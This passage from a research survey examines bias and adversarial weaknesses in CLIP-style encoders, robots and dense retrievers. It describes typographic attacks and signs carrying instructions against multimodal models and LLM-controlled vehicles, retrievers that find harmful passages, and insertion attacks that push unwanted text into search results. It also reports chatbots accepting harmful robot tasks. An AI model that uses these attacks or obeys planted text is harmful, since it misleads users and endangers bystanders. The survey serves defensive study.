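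Retraining one part of a system can reduce a bias that comes from another part. In the RAG experiments, Kim and colleagues removed a strong preference for men from a chatbot's answers by retraining only the encoder. But Llama 405B's answers had a bias of −0.57 even when it was given no documents, so that bias did not come from the encoder. Similarly, retraining PaliGemma 2's language model could teach it to compensate for bias in the image vectors, which would hide a fault in the encoder.

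To isolate the influence of images, Raj, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *VIGNETTE*, compared how often Meta's Llama 3.2 selected people for various roles with and without pictures of them. With pictures, it selected people described as British, Scottish or European more often, and people described as Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese or Pakistani less often. They attribute this difference to the vision encoder, but the layers that connect the encoder to the language model could also have caused it, as could the pictures themselves. An image generator made the pictures, and it could have drawn some groups less favourably than others.

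### A robot that chooses between faces

In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) looked for social bias in a robot's physical actions. They tested an existing system that uses a frozen CLIP model to interpret commands such as "pack the yellow block in the brown box". A separately trained network combines CLIP's output with images from an overhead camera and decides what to pick up and where to put it.

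The experiment took place entirely in a simulator. In each trial, the researchers put two blocks in front of a robot arm. Each block had a passport-style photograph of a different person on every side. The photographs came from a research collection of 597 people who had stated their own race and sex. The robot then received one of 62 commands to pack a block described by a word such as "person", "doctor" or "criminal". It could make up to three moves per trial, and the researchers ran 1.3 million trials.

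Across all commands, the robot put roughly 40% of the blocks with women's faces into the box, and 50% of those with men's faces. The largest difference was between Black women and Asian men, at 11.7 percentage points. Of the 28 possible comparisons between groups, 27 were statistically significant, though with this many trials even a tiny difference would be.

The results for individual commands are more telling. The researchers divided each group's rate by the rate for white men under the same command, and compared the result with the one for "person block":

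- The robot chose Black men about 10% more often for "criminal".
- It chose Latino men about 10% more often for "janitor".
- It chose women of every group less often for "doctor".
- It chose Black women and Latina women more often for "homemaker".

Hundt and colleagues didn't test the robot with a different or repaired encoder, so their experiment doesn't isolate CLIP as directly as the RAG experiments isolate the retriever. The robot's general preference for men could have come partly from the trained network, which might detect some photographs more easily than others. But that doesn't explain well why the robot chose different faces when only a word in the command changed. The trained network had learned to move objects around a table, and nothing in those tasks would have taught it to associate certain faces with the word "criminal", so CLIP is the most likely source of that association.

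A face can't show whether someone is a criminal or a doctor, so the right response to most of these commands was to do nothing. The robot took no action in 33% of trials. Hundt and colleagues count these as successful refusals, but point out that a robot that was switched off would score 100%. They knew of no existing method that would let such a robot refuse an improper command outright. CLIP can't refuse anything, and the network that controls the arm was trained only to carry out commands.

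### Robots that discriminate without an image encoder

Many newer robots use a language model to plan their actions, and that model alone can be a source of discrimination. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested two language models without a camera or image encoder. They gave the models short descriptions of a robot's task and of a person. One prompt described a factory robot that had to decide whether its trust in someone should be low, medium or high. They calculated the probability the model gave to each option and assumed the robot would act on the most probable one.

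OpenAI's GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to people described as "mute" or "gypsy" with a probability above 0.7. For carrying a heavy box, its probability of selecting a non-disabled person over a disabled one was higher by an average of 0.98, whatever the disability. For cooking dinner, the difference was 0.67. Mistral 7B assigned high security risk to people described as Palestinian, Muslim or Middle Eastern with a probability of at least 0.7.

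The two models had different biases. Mistral 7B had a bias of 0.33 in favor of disabled people for carrying the box. Small changes in wording also affected the results. GPT-3.5 predicted that a "gypsy" person's office would be dirty but didn't predict this for a "Romani" person, although both words refer to the same group.

Repairing CLIP would not fix any of this, because the bias is in the policy. A robot with both an image encoder and a language model could discriminate at either stage. The encoder might wrongly assign someone to a group, and the language model might then treat the person worse because of it. Azeem and colleagues assumed that the prompt would mention personal characteristics, but a developer can often leave them out. The models they tested are also several generations old, and in Abdullah X's 2026 test, Chilean surnames had little effect on the decisions of most of the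 newer models tested.

A language model can at least refuse a task, which the CLIP-based robot couldn't. Azeem and colleagues asked four chatbots available in December 2023 to judge whether a robot should carry out harmful tasks. Microsoft's Copilot rated one task acceptable, Google's Gemini three, ChatGPT eight, and a Llama 2-based chatbot ten. All four accepted taking away people's mobility aids without permission.

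The refusals often depended on whether the request named the harm. All four chatbots rejected a task labelled "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and the Llama 2 chatbot accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes.

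## Tests with misleading text in images, from encoder to robot

Because CLIP represents images and text in a shared space, a written word in an image can change how it classifies an object. Two months after OpenAI announced CLIP, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that when they taped a piece of paper with the word "iPod" to an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with near certainty. Researchers call this a typographic attack, in which someone places a misleading word in a scene and a model reports the word instead of the object.

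### Why a label counts as evidence

Goh and colleagues studied CLIP's neurons, the units of a network that each output one number. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, to the comic-book hero Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". Another responded to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". According to OpenAI's account of the work, activating that neuron was enough to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

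Contrastive training probably encourages encoders to confuse a written word with the thing it names. Photographs on the web often contain words that also appear in their captions, such as the name on a shop front or a book cover. Placing a picture of the word "taxi" close to the text "taxi" therefore lowers the loss, and nothing in the loss separates a picture of a taxi from a picture of the word.

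Suppose a photograph shows a clock next to a sticky note, and CLIP has to choose between two labels. The similarities here are invented:

| Photograph | Similarity to "a photo of a clock" | Similarity to "a photo of a taxi" | Label chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock with a blank note | 0.27 | 0.17 | Clock |
| Clock with a note that says "taxi" | 0.22 | 0.24 | Taxi |

The word has moved the embedding far enough towards "taxi" that the taxi now scores higher than the clock. If a program turns the two scores into probabilities with a temperature of 0.01, the gap of 0.02 becomes 88% for the taxi and 12% for the clock. But the clock is still present in the embedding, since its similarity only fell from 0.27 to 0.22.

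Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in the Alignment Newsletter in 2021. He wrote that CLIP might well "know" that the picture shows an apple with a paper label, but the test allows only one answer from a fixed list. A reader pointed him to experiments in which better wording for the listed answers made the attack much less effective. This is a fair defence of CLIP, but it is less helpful to developers using the model, because they have to write the list before they know what text will appear in the images.

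The same trait helps when the label is true. In *Pixels still beat text*, Stanislav Fort wrote the correct class names by hand and pasted them onto the photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten classes. CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%.

### Sticky notes and 99 encoders

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) presents a more varied collection of real attacks than earlier papers. Nine people used their phones to photograph everyday objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word or phrase. The 1,162 photographs cover 660 object labels and 206 words or phrases, such as "honey" and "no left turn". The largest earlier collection had 1,000 photographs but only 100 objects and 100 words.

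The researchers made two altered copies of every photograph. In one, they covered the writing with the colour of the note. In the other, they put the word back in a computer font. The room, lighting and object stay the same, so any difference in accuracy between the copies must come from the writing.

Westerhoff and colleagues tested 99 encoders, which had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note. Handwritten words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, and printed ones by 36. Printed words seem to be a stronger attack on encoders than handwriting, although the researchers consider them a good stand-in for it. Encoders that scored above 90% on the clean copies misclassified an average of 154 photographs only with the printed word, and 18 only with the handwritten one.

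Guessing between the two options would give 50%. One of OpenAI's own CLIP encoders, ViT-L/14 at a resolution of 336 pixels, scored 99.22% on the clean copies and 33.85% on the photographs with handwritten notes, where it chose the written word about two-thirds of the time. The test favours the attacker because the word on the note is always one of the two options.

The average loss of 26 points includes 13 encoders that lost almost nothing. These had the least training and scored only 73% to 91% on the clean copies, and they had probably never learned to read text in images. Without them, the average loss is about 30 points.

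Westerhoff and colleagues compared encoders with the same architecture, ViT-B/16, to examine the effect of training data. The table shows six of them and the amount of training each received, as given in the model's name.

| Training data | Image-text pairs processed | Accuracy with handwritten notes |
|---|---|---|
| CommonPool, captions that match ImageNet class names | About 1 billion | 91.8% |
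| CommonPool, unfiltered | About 1 billion | 88.7% |
| DataComp, large | About 1 billion | 80.1% |
| CommonPool, pairs that CLIP scored as similar | About 1 billion | 71.2% |
| LAION-2B | About 34 billion | 69.2% |
| DataComp, extra large | About 13 billion | 68.4% |

The full range, from 68% to 92%, overstates the effect of the choice of data, because the encoders at the low end mostly also had far more training, and so more chances to learn to read.

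The CommonPool rows are a fairer comparison because the encoders have the same architecture and amount of training. Keeping only the image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored as similar cut accuracy from 88.7% to 71.2%. CLIP would tend to give a high score to a picture that contains the words of its own caption, so this filter probably selected pictures with writing in them. If so, the new encoder acquired CLIP's weakness through the choice of training data, although the two share no weights.

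Larger notes also caused more errors. The encoder's parameter count made no clear difference. SigLIP, which is similar to CLIP but uses a different training loss, did somewhat better than CLIP when both had the same training data (75.8% against 69.0%), but that comparison covers only two models of each kind.

### What LLaVA gets from its encoder

All the LLaVA systems in the study use the OpenAI encoder that scored 33.85%, so they can be used to test whether a system inherits its encoder's response to misleading text. Westerhoff and colleagues showed each system a photograph, asked what it depicted, and offered the same two options as before.

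| System | Size of the language model | Clean copies | Handwritten notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder alone | None | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA with Llama 3 | 8 billion parameters | 98.1% | 39.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 7 billion | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 13 billion | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 34 billion | 99.0% | 84.9% |

If the systems had copied the encoder's choices, all four would have scored about 34%. The largest system's score fell by 14 points, while the encoder's fell by 65. A language model can't add information that the vectors lack, so the vectors must still have contained information about both the clock and the word. The larger language model seems to recover the distinction between the object and the text on the note.

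Some of the improvement may not come from the language model. The encoder's own score comes from its single summary vector, and a few attention heads seem to add information about written words to it. LLaVA uses a grid of vectors instead, in which the note and the clock may remain easier to separate.

Scores don't rise steadily with size, either. The 13-billion-parameter system did no better than the 7-billion one, and the system with Llama 3 did much worse than both. In Google's Gemma 3 family, scores were 58.1% at 4 billion parameters, 52.0% at 12 billion and 81.7% at 27 billion. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion, scored 71.0%, well below the largest LLaVA. These language models also differ in their training, and Westerhoff and colleagues don't report whether training changed the encoder's weights in any of the LLaVA systems. Size is a plausible cause of the improvement, but this comparison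 can't isolate its effect.

The largest LLaVA gets its higher score even though it can read the misleading word, and it usually still names the object. Westerhoff and colleagues point out that LLaVA systems with larger language models also do better on tests that require reading, such as questions about signs and labels. Some lightly trained encoders also resist misleading text, but probably because they can't read it.

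A more direct test of inheritance is to change the encoder and keep the language model and training data the same. Westerhoff and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA 1.5. They replaced OpenAI's encoder with CLIPA, which had by itself scored 74.76% on the handwritten notes, and repeated LLaVA's training.

| Encoder in LLaVA 1.5 | Encoder alone, handwritten notes | LLaVA, clean copies | LLaVA, handwritten notes |
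|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 33.9% | 97.2% | 54.7% |
| CLIPA | 74.8% | 89.7% | 45.5% |

The system did slightly worse with the better encoder. Handwritten notes lowered its score by 44 points, compared with 42 with the original encoder, so the better encoder's 41-point advantage had disappeared.

This result comes from only one small language model, and the researchers didn't adjust the training settings for the new encoder. The new system also did worse on ordinary tests, which suggests that the parts worked badly together. Westerhoff and colleagues mention that another team found the opposite when it gave LLaVA an encoder trained to withstand deliberate attacks. The whole system became more resistant, including to misleading text. Still, a developer can't choose an encoder by its score on sticky-note tests and assume that the finished system will be as resistant.

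### Newer models and better-chosen words

The strongest models in the SCAM tests made few errors. Handwritten notes lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 2.7 points and that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 by about 8. Smaller models have since caught up on these photographs, but other kinds of text still mislead them. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested four models on SCAM and on two collections with more carefully chosen words. In one, SceneTAP, a language model plans text that fits naturally into the scene, and in the other, a multimodal model writes misleading text for each picture. The table gives accuracy under attack.

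| Model | SCAM, handwritten notes | SceneTAP | Text written by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 89.7% | 71.9% | 17.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 8 billion | 92.9% | 72.3% | 11.3% |
| InternVL3.5, 8 billion | 78.7% | 59.3% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.1% | 86.8% | 54.8% |

Two of the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters beat the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA on the sticky notes, so resisting a simple label doesn't require a language model that large. The collections contain different pictures and questions, which may explain part of the difference between columns. Even so, a score of 4.5% means the model gave the wrong answer almost every time, and a model with a high SCAM score can evidently still be misled by a better-chosen word.

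In *Textural or Textual*, Wang and Ma (2025) asked whether such models represent the meaning of a written word or mainly the look of its letters. Lu and colleagues' experiments suggest that multimodal language models represent the meaning. They took 600 pictures with misleading text added and altered only that text. Changes to its look, such as blurring, rotation or a new font, raised average accuracy from 57.1% to 64.6%. Changes to its meaning raised accuracy to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% for clean pictures. But two of the five changes to meaning removed the text altogether, so they would have helped under either explanation.

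In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the misleading text with words related or unrelated to the question. For a question about the colour of a cloth, for instance, the name of a colour is related and an abstract noun isn't. Unrelated words had little effect on the answers, whether or not they fitted the picture. Related words that didn't fit the picture did more harm.

In a system like LLaVA, the image encoder never receives the question, so it can't give more weight to words in the image that relate to the question. The language model has to make that connection. These attacks therefore seem to depend on the policy as well as the encoder.

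In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) intervened in the attention heads that respond most to text. This raised the accuracy of five CLIP encoders under attack by 8 to 36 points, depending on the encoder and the test. The team then switched off such heads in the encoders of seven multimodal models, and average accuracy rose by 0.01 to 1.73 points. These small gains also suggest that the encoder's text-reading heads aren't the main source of the multimodal models' errors, though the two interventions weren't identical and the team may have missed some of the relevant heads in the newer encoders.

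The same experiment provides more evidence on size. The questions came from RIO-Bench, which *Read or Ignore?* (2025) introduced to test whether a model can use text when it is relevant and ignore it when it isn't. On pictures with misleading text and no intervention, the models scored as follows:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 63.0% (4 billion parameters) | 70.1% (8 billion), 65.0% (30 billion) |
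| InternVL3.5 | 58.2% (8 billion) | 53.1% (14 billion) |
| Gemma 3 | 44.4% (4 billion) | 48.2% (12 billion) |

A larger model did worse than a smaller one in two of the three families. The models were scored only under attack, so we can't tell how many errors the misleading words caused.

For models released around the start of 2026, the closest evidence comes from a different task, describing scientific figures. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) altered the figures' captions and graded the models' descriptions. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 91.3 with the altered captions, compared with 91.6 and 90.2 with the originals. Microsoft's smaller Phi-4 Multimodal scored only 61.7 and showed almost no resistance to the false captions. The results suggest that leading models can disregard misleading text in at least some settings. However, a false caption isn't the same as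 a label on an object, and none of these tests covers the leading models of late 2026.

Warning a model about misleading text has had mixed results. Westerhoff and colleagues added "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to their question, but errors stayed about as common. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) reports that LLaVA 1.5 improved when the prompt told it to answer "unaffected by typographic texts".

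### A household robot that fetches the sticker

*Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) tests how the error affects a robot's actions. In a simulated home, the robot had to find an object such as a cup, pick it up and carry it to a given place. The researchers put a sticker with the object's name on a surface along the robot's likely route, closer to its starting point than the object was.

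The researchers had to change the robot before running this test because HomeRobot, the system they started with, recognises objects with a detector called DETIC, which they describe as not susceptible to written words. They kept DETIC to locate objects and added a frozen CLIP encoder to identify them. CLIP compared each detected piece of the image with the name of the wanted object. If the best match had a cosine similarity above 0.28, CLIP's label replaced DETIC's.

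They set the threshold at 0.28 because, without stickers, the wrong objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25 and the right one between 0.28 and 0.30. If the robot is looking for a cup, a bowl might score 0.23, the cup 0.29, and a sticker with the word "cup" also 0.29. The threshold excludes the bowl but not the sticker, and raising it enough to exclude the sticker would exclude the cup too.

The robot failed most of the benchmark's 1,199 episodes even without a sticker, which made them unusable for the test. In 860 it never found the object. Iranmanesh and Liu kept the 10 episodes in which it completed the whole task and the 49 in which it failed only at putting the object down. With the sticker present, the robot chose the wrong object in 40 of these 59 episodes, or 67.8%. It delivered the wrong object in seven of the 40, and in the other 33 it carried the object across the home but failed to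 put it down, as it had without the sticker.

The robot keeps a three-dimensional map of the home, divided into 5-centimetre cubes, and stores a label for each object it has identified. Once CLIP had labelled the sticker as the cup, the error stayed in the map. In several episodes, the robot explored elsewhere for a few seconds and then returned to pick up the sticker, relying on the stored label without checking again before grasping.

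In 37 of the 40 episodes, the robot picked up the sticker itself. In the other three, a sticker was partly hidden behind a knife, and the robot picked up the knife. The simulator doesn't model contact between the gripper and an object, so the gripper only has to get close enough to pick something up. A real gripper might not be able to lift a sticker off a table.

As Iranmanesh and Liu say, 67.8% is an exact figure for the 59 episodes, but it is a much less certain guide to other homes and objects. Even if the episodes were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 78%. Iranmanesh and Liu also report no trials with a blank sticker or an unrelated word, which would have shown how often the robot picks up stickers for other reasons.

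The experiment is good evidence that a robot can inherit this weakness when its developer uses CLIP's score to identify objects. It doesn't show that household robots in general have the weakness, since this one acquired it only when the researchers added CLIP. They argue that their design resembles other robots that identify objects with CLIP. They also say they fooled EmbCLIP, a navigation system built by another team, but they don't give a success rate.

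Misleading signs can affect other machines too. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) used them against simulated drones, simulated driverless cars and a real robotic vehicle, all controlled by multimodal language models. The signs could contain instructions as well as labels. If a vehicle reads an instruction correctly and follows it, the encoder may have worked properly, but the policy has treated a stranger's sign as a command.

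### A fault of capability, robustness or alignment

The attack works only on an encoder that can read, so a lack of capability is a poor description of what goes wrong in CLIP. An encoder that couldn't read would do well on SCAM but be useless for finding a receipt or a street sign. Removing the ability later does similar harm. When Lu and colleagues replaced the text that seemed likely to influence the answer and always accepted the new answer, Qwen2.5-VL kept only about 40% of its score on questions that required reading.

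Most researchers treat the attacks as a robustness problem, in which a small change to the input causes a large error. That fits the results, since most of the encoders were almost always right about the clean copies. But the word on the note is part of what the photograph shows rather than noise, and an embedding that left it out would describe the photograph less completely.

Whether an encoder should read text in images depends on its use. Someone searching a photo library for "taxi" may want pictures of the word as well as the car, while a robot looking for a cup should ignore the word "cup". CLIP's image encoder gives an image the same vector for either use. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that also takes an instruction, so a user or developer can specify whether it should represent the text or the object.

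Being misled by text in an image is harder to excuse in a multimodal language model than in an encoder. In the SCAM test, the model is asked what the picture depicts, so if it answers with the word on the note, it has failed to do what the user asked.

Even a clear request may not settle which words in an image to use. A driverless car has to follow "no left turn" on a road sign and ignore the same words on a sticky note. It has to read the words correctly in both cases, but also determine whether whoever put them there had authority over traffic.

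## Tests of what retrievers fetch and what they miss

A text retriever can rank a page that repeats the words of a question above the page that answers it. It can also do harm when it works as intended, by finding dangerous instructions for someone who wants them. And among equally relevant pages, it can favour some sources over others. These problems need separate tests because a change that reduces one can make another worse.

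### Finding dangerous instructions

*Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval* (BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy, 2025) introduces AdvBench-IR, a benchmark that measures how well retrievers serve harmful requests. Its 520 malicious queries cover subjects such as cybercrime, weapons, harassment and disinformation. Real harmful documents are hard to collect, so the researchers had a language model, Mistral 7B, write one for each query. They cut these documents into 1,796 short passages and mixed them with passages from Wikipedia.

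They then tested how often six retrievers found a passage written for the query. For comparison, they tested the same retrievers on ordinary questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, two standard collections whose answers are in Wikipedia.

| Retriever | Malicious queries, right passage first | Malicious queries, right passage in top five | Natural Questions, answer first | TriviaQA, answer first |
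|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 15.96% | 34.42% | 44.52% | 53.12% |
| Contriever | 50.19% | 71.92% | 40.58% | 53.09% |
| LLM2Vec | 61.35% | 81.92% | 50.91% | 66.62% |
| NV-Embed | 59.04% | 78.46% | 59.61% | 72.29% |
| Promptriever | 49.23% | 78.08% | 50.22% | 66.83% |
| BGE-en-icl | 52.69% | 78.46% | 62.66% | 74.65% |

The last four retrievers started as language models. They did better than the two older ones on ordinary questions and also put the right harmful passage in the top five more often. BehnamGhader and colleagues describe the two abilities as strongly correlated. When only the top-ranked passage counts, the correlation between malicious queries and Natural Questions is weaker, in large part because of DPR. It works out at about 0.48 across the six retrievers. DPR beat Contriever on Natural Questions but did far worse on malicious queries, perhaps because its training data consisted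 of questions and most of the malicious queries are commands.

LLM2Vec and Promptriever come from versions of Llama 3.1 that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, but that training made little visible difference. The two retrievers ranked the right passage first for 61% and 49% of the malicious queries, compared with 59% and 53% for the other two retrievers made from language models. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the four also differ in their later training. But the result is unsurprising, since refusal training mainly changes what a model writes.

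Promptriever can also follow detailed instructions about what to look for. For each of 50 of the malicious queries, the researchers generated ten alternative documents and a specific request for each document. The matching document ranked about third on average, so a user could pick out one variant from many similar ones.

When the researchers put ten of NV-Embed's results into the prompt of Llama 3 8B, a safety classifier flagged 67.12% of its answers as harmful. Most of those results were harmful passages. An ordinary document collection wouldn't contain a made-to-order answer to every malicious request. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025), which used Wikipedia, only 5.3% of the retrieved document sets contained a harmful answer to the query. But Wikipedia does contain some harmful answers. For *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) started from its articles and had a language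 model write 987 harmful questions that those articles answer.

### Who could refuse

A retriever scores high on AdvBench-IR by finding passages that match harmful queries. Matching passages to queries is what a general-purpose encoder is built to do, so it is hard to call a high score a fault. A police analyst and a criminal might type the same query, and the encoder receives only the text. Nobody trained DPR to avoid harmful material, so its low score isn't a sign of caution.

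BehnamGhader and colleagues want retrievers that cannot serve malicious requests but still answer ordinary ones. Their case is strongest for a search engine without a language model, because no later component could refuse a request. Even there, the operator could remove dangerous documents or block some queries with a separate classifier, and the encoder would still work for people with a good reason to find such documents, such as content moderators. Refusal can be partly built into the encoder. LLM2Vec-Gen, a later method from BehnamGhader and colleagues, embeds the answer a language model would probably give, which may be a refusal. This reduced harmful retrieval by up to 22.6%.

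In a RAG system, the language model receives both the request and the documents, so it is better placed to refuse, but it doesn't do so reliably. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out the retriever and gave Wikipedia articles directly to five open language models, along with a balanced selection of 346 of their harmful questions. The table shows how often each model gave the correct harmful answer, and how well it answered ordinary questions when the prompt contained the answer.

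| Language model | Harmful, no articles | Harmful, related articles without the answer | Harmful, article with the answer | Ordinary, article with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 12.7% | 41.0% | 91.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 4.3% | 41.3% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 8.7% | 74.9% | 90.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 17.3% | 82.9% | 82.4% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 18.8% | 90.7% | 84.4% |

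A retriever that missed the crucial article would prevent many of these answers, but it would presumably miss articles on ordinary subjects too. Phi-4 shows that a system can be good at using documents and still be safer. It was the best of the five on ordinary questions and the least likely to give the harmful answer when an article contained it.

Some systems could refuse earlier, before anything reaches the retriever. A search agent is a language model that decides whether to search and writes its own queries. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) found that agents produced harmful answers up to twice as often as the same language models without search, and that unsafe queries and harmful answers tended to occur together. They trained agents with rewards for safe, helpful answers and for safe queries. In a 7-billion-parameter agent, this cut harmful answers by more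 than 90%, while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed close to that of an agent trained only for accuracy. The training changed only the agent's language model, which suggests that developers can greatly reduce harmful answers without a retriever that refuses.

### Short, early and repetitive text

When a retriever prefers the wrong evidence, it fails at its own task. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, looked for the causes with pairs of documents that differ in one respect. They started from a dataset in which people had marked individual facts in Wikipedia articles, such as the fact that Ubisoft published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. They turned each fact into a question and used the marked sentences to build the documents. Each test had 250 questions. In the four tests below, both documents contain the answer, but the retrievers gave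 higher scores to the first kind:

| Preference | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Short text | The sentence with the answer, alone | The same sentence followed by the rest of the article |
| Early text | The answer at the start | The answer at the end |
| Literal matches | A name spelled as in the question | Another version of the same name |
| Repetition | The answer and two sentences that repeat the name | The answer and two sentences that don't mention it |

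To compare the tests, the researchers divided the average difference in score by its standard error:

t = d̄ / (s / √n)

Here d̄ is the average difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of pairs. With 250 pairs, any t above 1.97 is statistically significant, so a significant difference can still be small. But Dragon+, one of the best retrievers tested, had a t of 16.62 in one comparison of names. Dividing by √250 gives 1.05, so the average difference was slightly larger than the standard deviation. If the differences follow a bell curve, the literal match scored higher in about 85% of pairs.

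The preference for short text probably comes from representing a whole document with one vector. In an invented two-number embedding, the first number stands for the video game and the second for everything else. The question and the sentence that answers it are both at (1, 0). If that sentence appears among eight sentences about a town, each at (0, 1), the average of all nine is about (0.11, 0.89), which has a cosine similarity of 0.12 to the question. A short text that mentions the game but not its publisher might be at (0.8, 0.6), with a similarity of 0.80.

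Fayyaz and colleagues then combined the preferences in a test much like this example. One document repeated the name from the question and added a sentence without the answer. The other had the answer in the middle of eight sentences from an unrelated article. Random guessing would pick the document with the answer half the time. Six encoders that produce one vector per document picked it between 0.4% and 2.4% of the time. ColBERTv2, which keeps a vector for every token, picked it 7.6% of the time, and ReasonIR-8B, a much larger encoder, picked it 8.0% of the time.

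These figures come from a deliberately extreme test, so they don't show how often ordinary searches fail. A page mostly about a town in Nigeria is an unlikely place to look for a game's publisher, and an embedding that represents the town is a fair description of the page. The researchers also examined 60 actual retrieval errors. Long documents played a part in 55%, literal matching in 18%, and the position of the answer in only 3%.

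To measure the effect on answers, the researchers gave the documents directly to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. With the document that held the answer, the two models answered correctly 93.6% and 88.0% of the time. With the repetitive document, accuracy fell to about the same level as with no document. They also made a version of the repetitive document with a false answer, such as the wrong publisher. The encoders scored this version above the true document in at least 98.8% of pairs, and giving it to the models lowered accuracy by 34% compared with no document.

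The language models also contributed to that drop, because the prompt instructed them to answer from the document they were given. They received only one document, whereas many real systems supply several, which gives the model a chance to detect a contradiction.

### Irrelevant sentences in relevant pages

Someone could exploit these preferences to get an advertisement or an insult in front of readers. Tamber and Lin (2025) tested two attacks in *Illusions of Relevance*, using queries from MS MARCO, a large set of web searches for which people have marked the relevant passages. In the first attack, they took the passage that a retriever ranked highest for a query, inserted a random sentence and added the altered copy to the collection. In the second, they added a text that repeated the query three times, followed by a string of random words. The table shows how often the new text ranked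 first in the whole collection.

| Retriever | Random sentence at the start | Random sentence at the end | Query repeated before random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | 2.5% | 6.8% | 43.5% |
| BGE-large | 8.7% | 10.7% | 38.6% |
| E5, unsupervised | 3.5% | 15.9% | 47.8% |
| E5, supervised | 9.9% | 23.1% | 22.7% |
| Arctic-embed | 8.9% | 14.0% | 30.5% |

Inserting an irrelevant sentence into a passage usually lowers its score, but sometimes raises it above the original's. The score rose more often when the sentence came at the end, which fits the retrievers' preference for early text. Passages with the sentence at the end reached the top five between 54% and 84% of the time. The larger BGE encoder was more vulnerable to inserted sentences than the smaller one.

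Tamber and Lin repeated the test with sentences from a collection of toxic text and compared them with random sentences of similar length. All five encoders ranked passages with toxic sentences first slightly more often than passages with random ones (20.8% against 16.5% for supervised E5, for example). Contrastive training does not penalize hateful content unless the training pairs happen to do so.

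A passage with a stray sentence still contains the answer, so this attack exposes people to unwanted text but doesn't necessarily hide the evidence. In the same paper, GPT-4o graded 53.2% of passages with a random sentence at the start as perfectly relevant, which is defensible if the passage still answers the query. The random words are a clearer failure for the encoders, because no reader could use them, and GPT-4o never gave those passages a good grade.

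### Machine-written text

Language models now produce much of the text that retrievers rank. In 2024, Sunhao Dai and colleagues reported that retrievers prefer machine-written passages to human-written ones with the same meaning, and called this "source bias". Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the result but noticed that all the retrievers in the original experiments had been trained on MS MARCO, so they tested retrievers before and after different kinds of training.

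They used two collections, SciFact (scientific claims) and NQ320K (general questions), and pooled the original passages with copies that Dai and colleagues had made by having Llama 2 rewrite every passage. The scores below, all for Contriever, are roughly the percentage of queries for which each version of the right passage came first.

| Contriever's training | SciFact, human | SciFact, machine | NQ320K, human | NQ320K, machine |
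|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised only | 27.7 | 22.7 | 23.5 | 19.6 |
| Then MS MARCO | 24.0 | 31.0 | 25.9 | 32.5 |
| Then the collection's human-written passages | 26.0 | 30.7 | 41.7 | 14.6 |
| Then the machine-written copies | 20.0 | 36.0 | 22.1 | 36.7 |

Contriever at first ranked human-written text above machine-written text, and training on MS MARCO reversed that. Training on human-written passages from NQ320K strengthened the original bias, so a bias toward machine-written text isn't built into retrievers.

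Xion and Nejdl's figures only partly support their conclusion that training on MS MARCO consistently shifts retrievers towards machine-written text. Across four retrievers and two collections, the preference for which version ranked first shifted towards machine-written text in five of the eight comparisons and away from it in three. Some of the retrievers they trained also became much worse at finding the right passage in either version, so those retrievers' preferences may not be a good guide to those of a well-trained model.

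Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, provide stronger evidence, from 13 retrievers and 14 datasets. They scored each retriever by subtracting the machine-written share of its top five results from the human-written share, weighting higher places more heavily (about 34% of the total for first place and 13% for fifth). The score runs from −1, when all five are machine-written, to 1, when all five are human-written. For the five retrievers trained mainly on human relevance labels, it was negative in all 70 combinations of retriever and dataset, from −0.010 to −0.340. General-purpose and unsupervised encoders gave mixed results. When they trained three unsupervised encoders on MS MARCO, the score moved towards machine-written text in 34 of 42 comparisons.

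MS MARCO dates from 2016, before modern language models, so the retrievers must have learned this preference from human writing. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that the passages people mark as relevant differ in style from the rest. In theory, the score that contrastive training aims for is, up to a constant,

s(q, d) = log [ p⁺(d | q) / p⁻(d) ]

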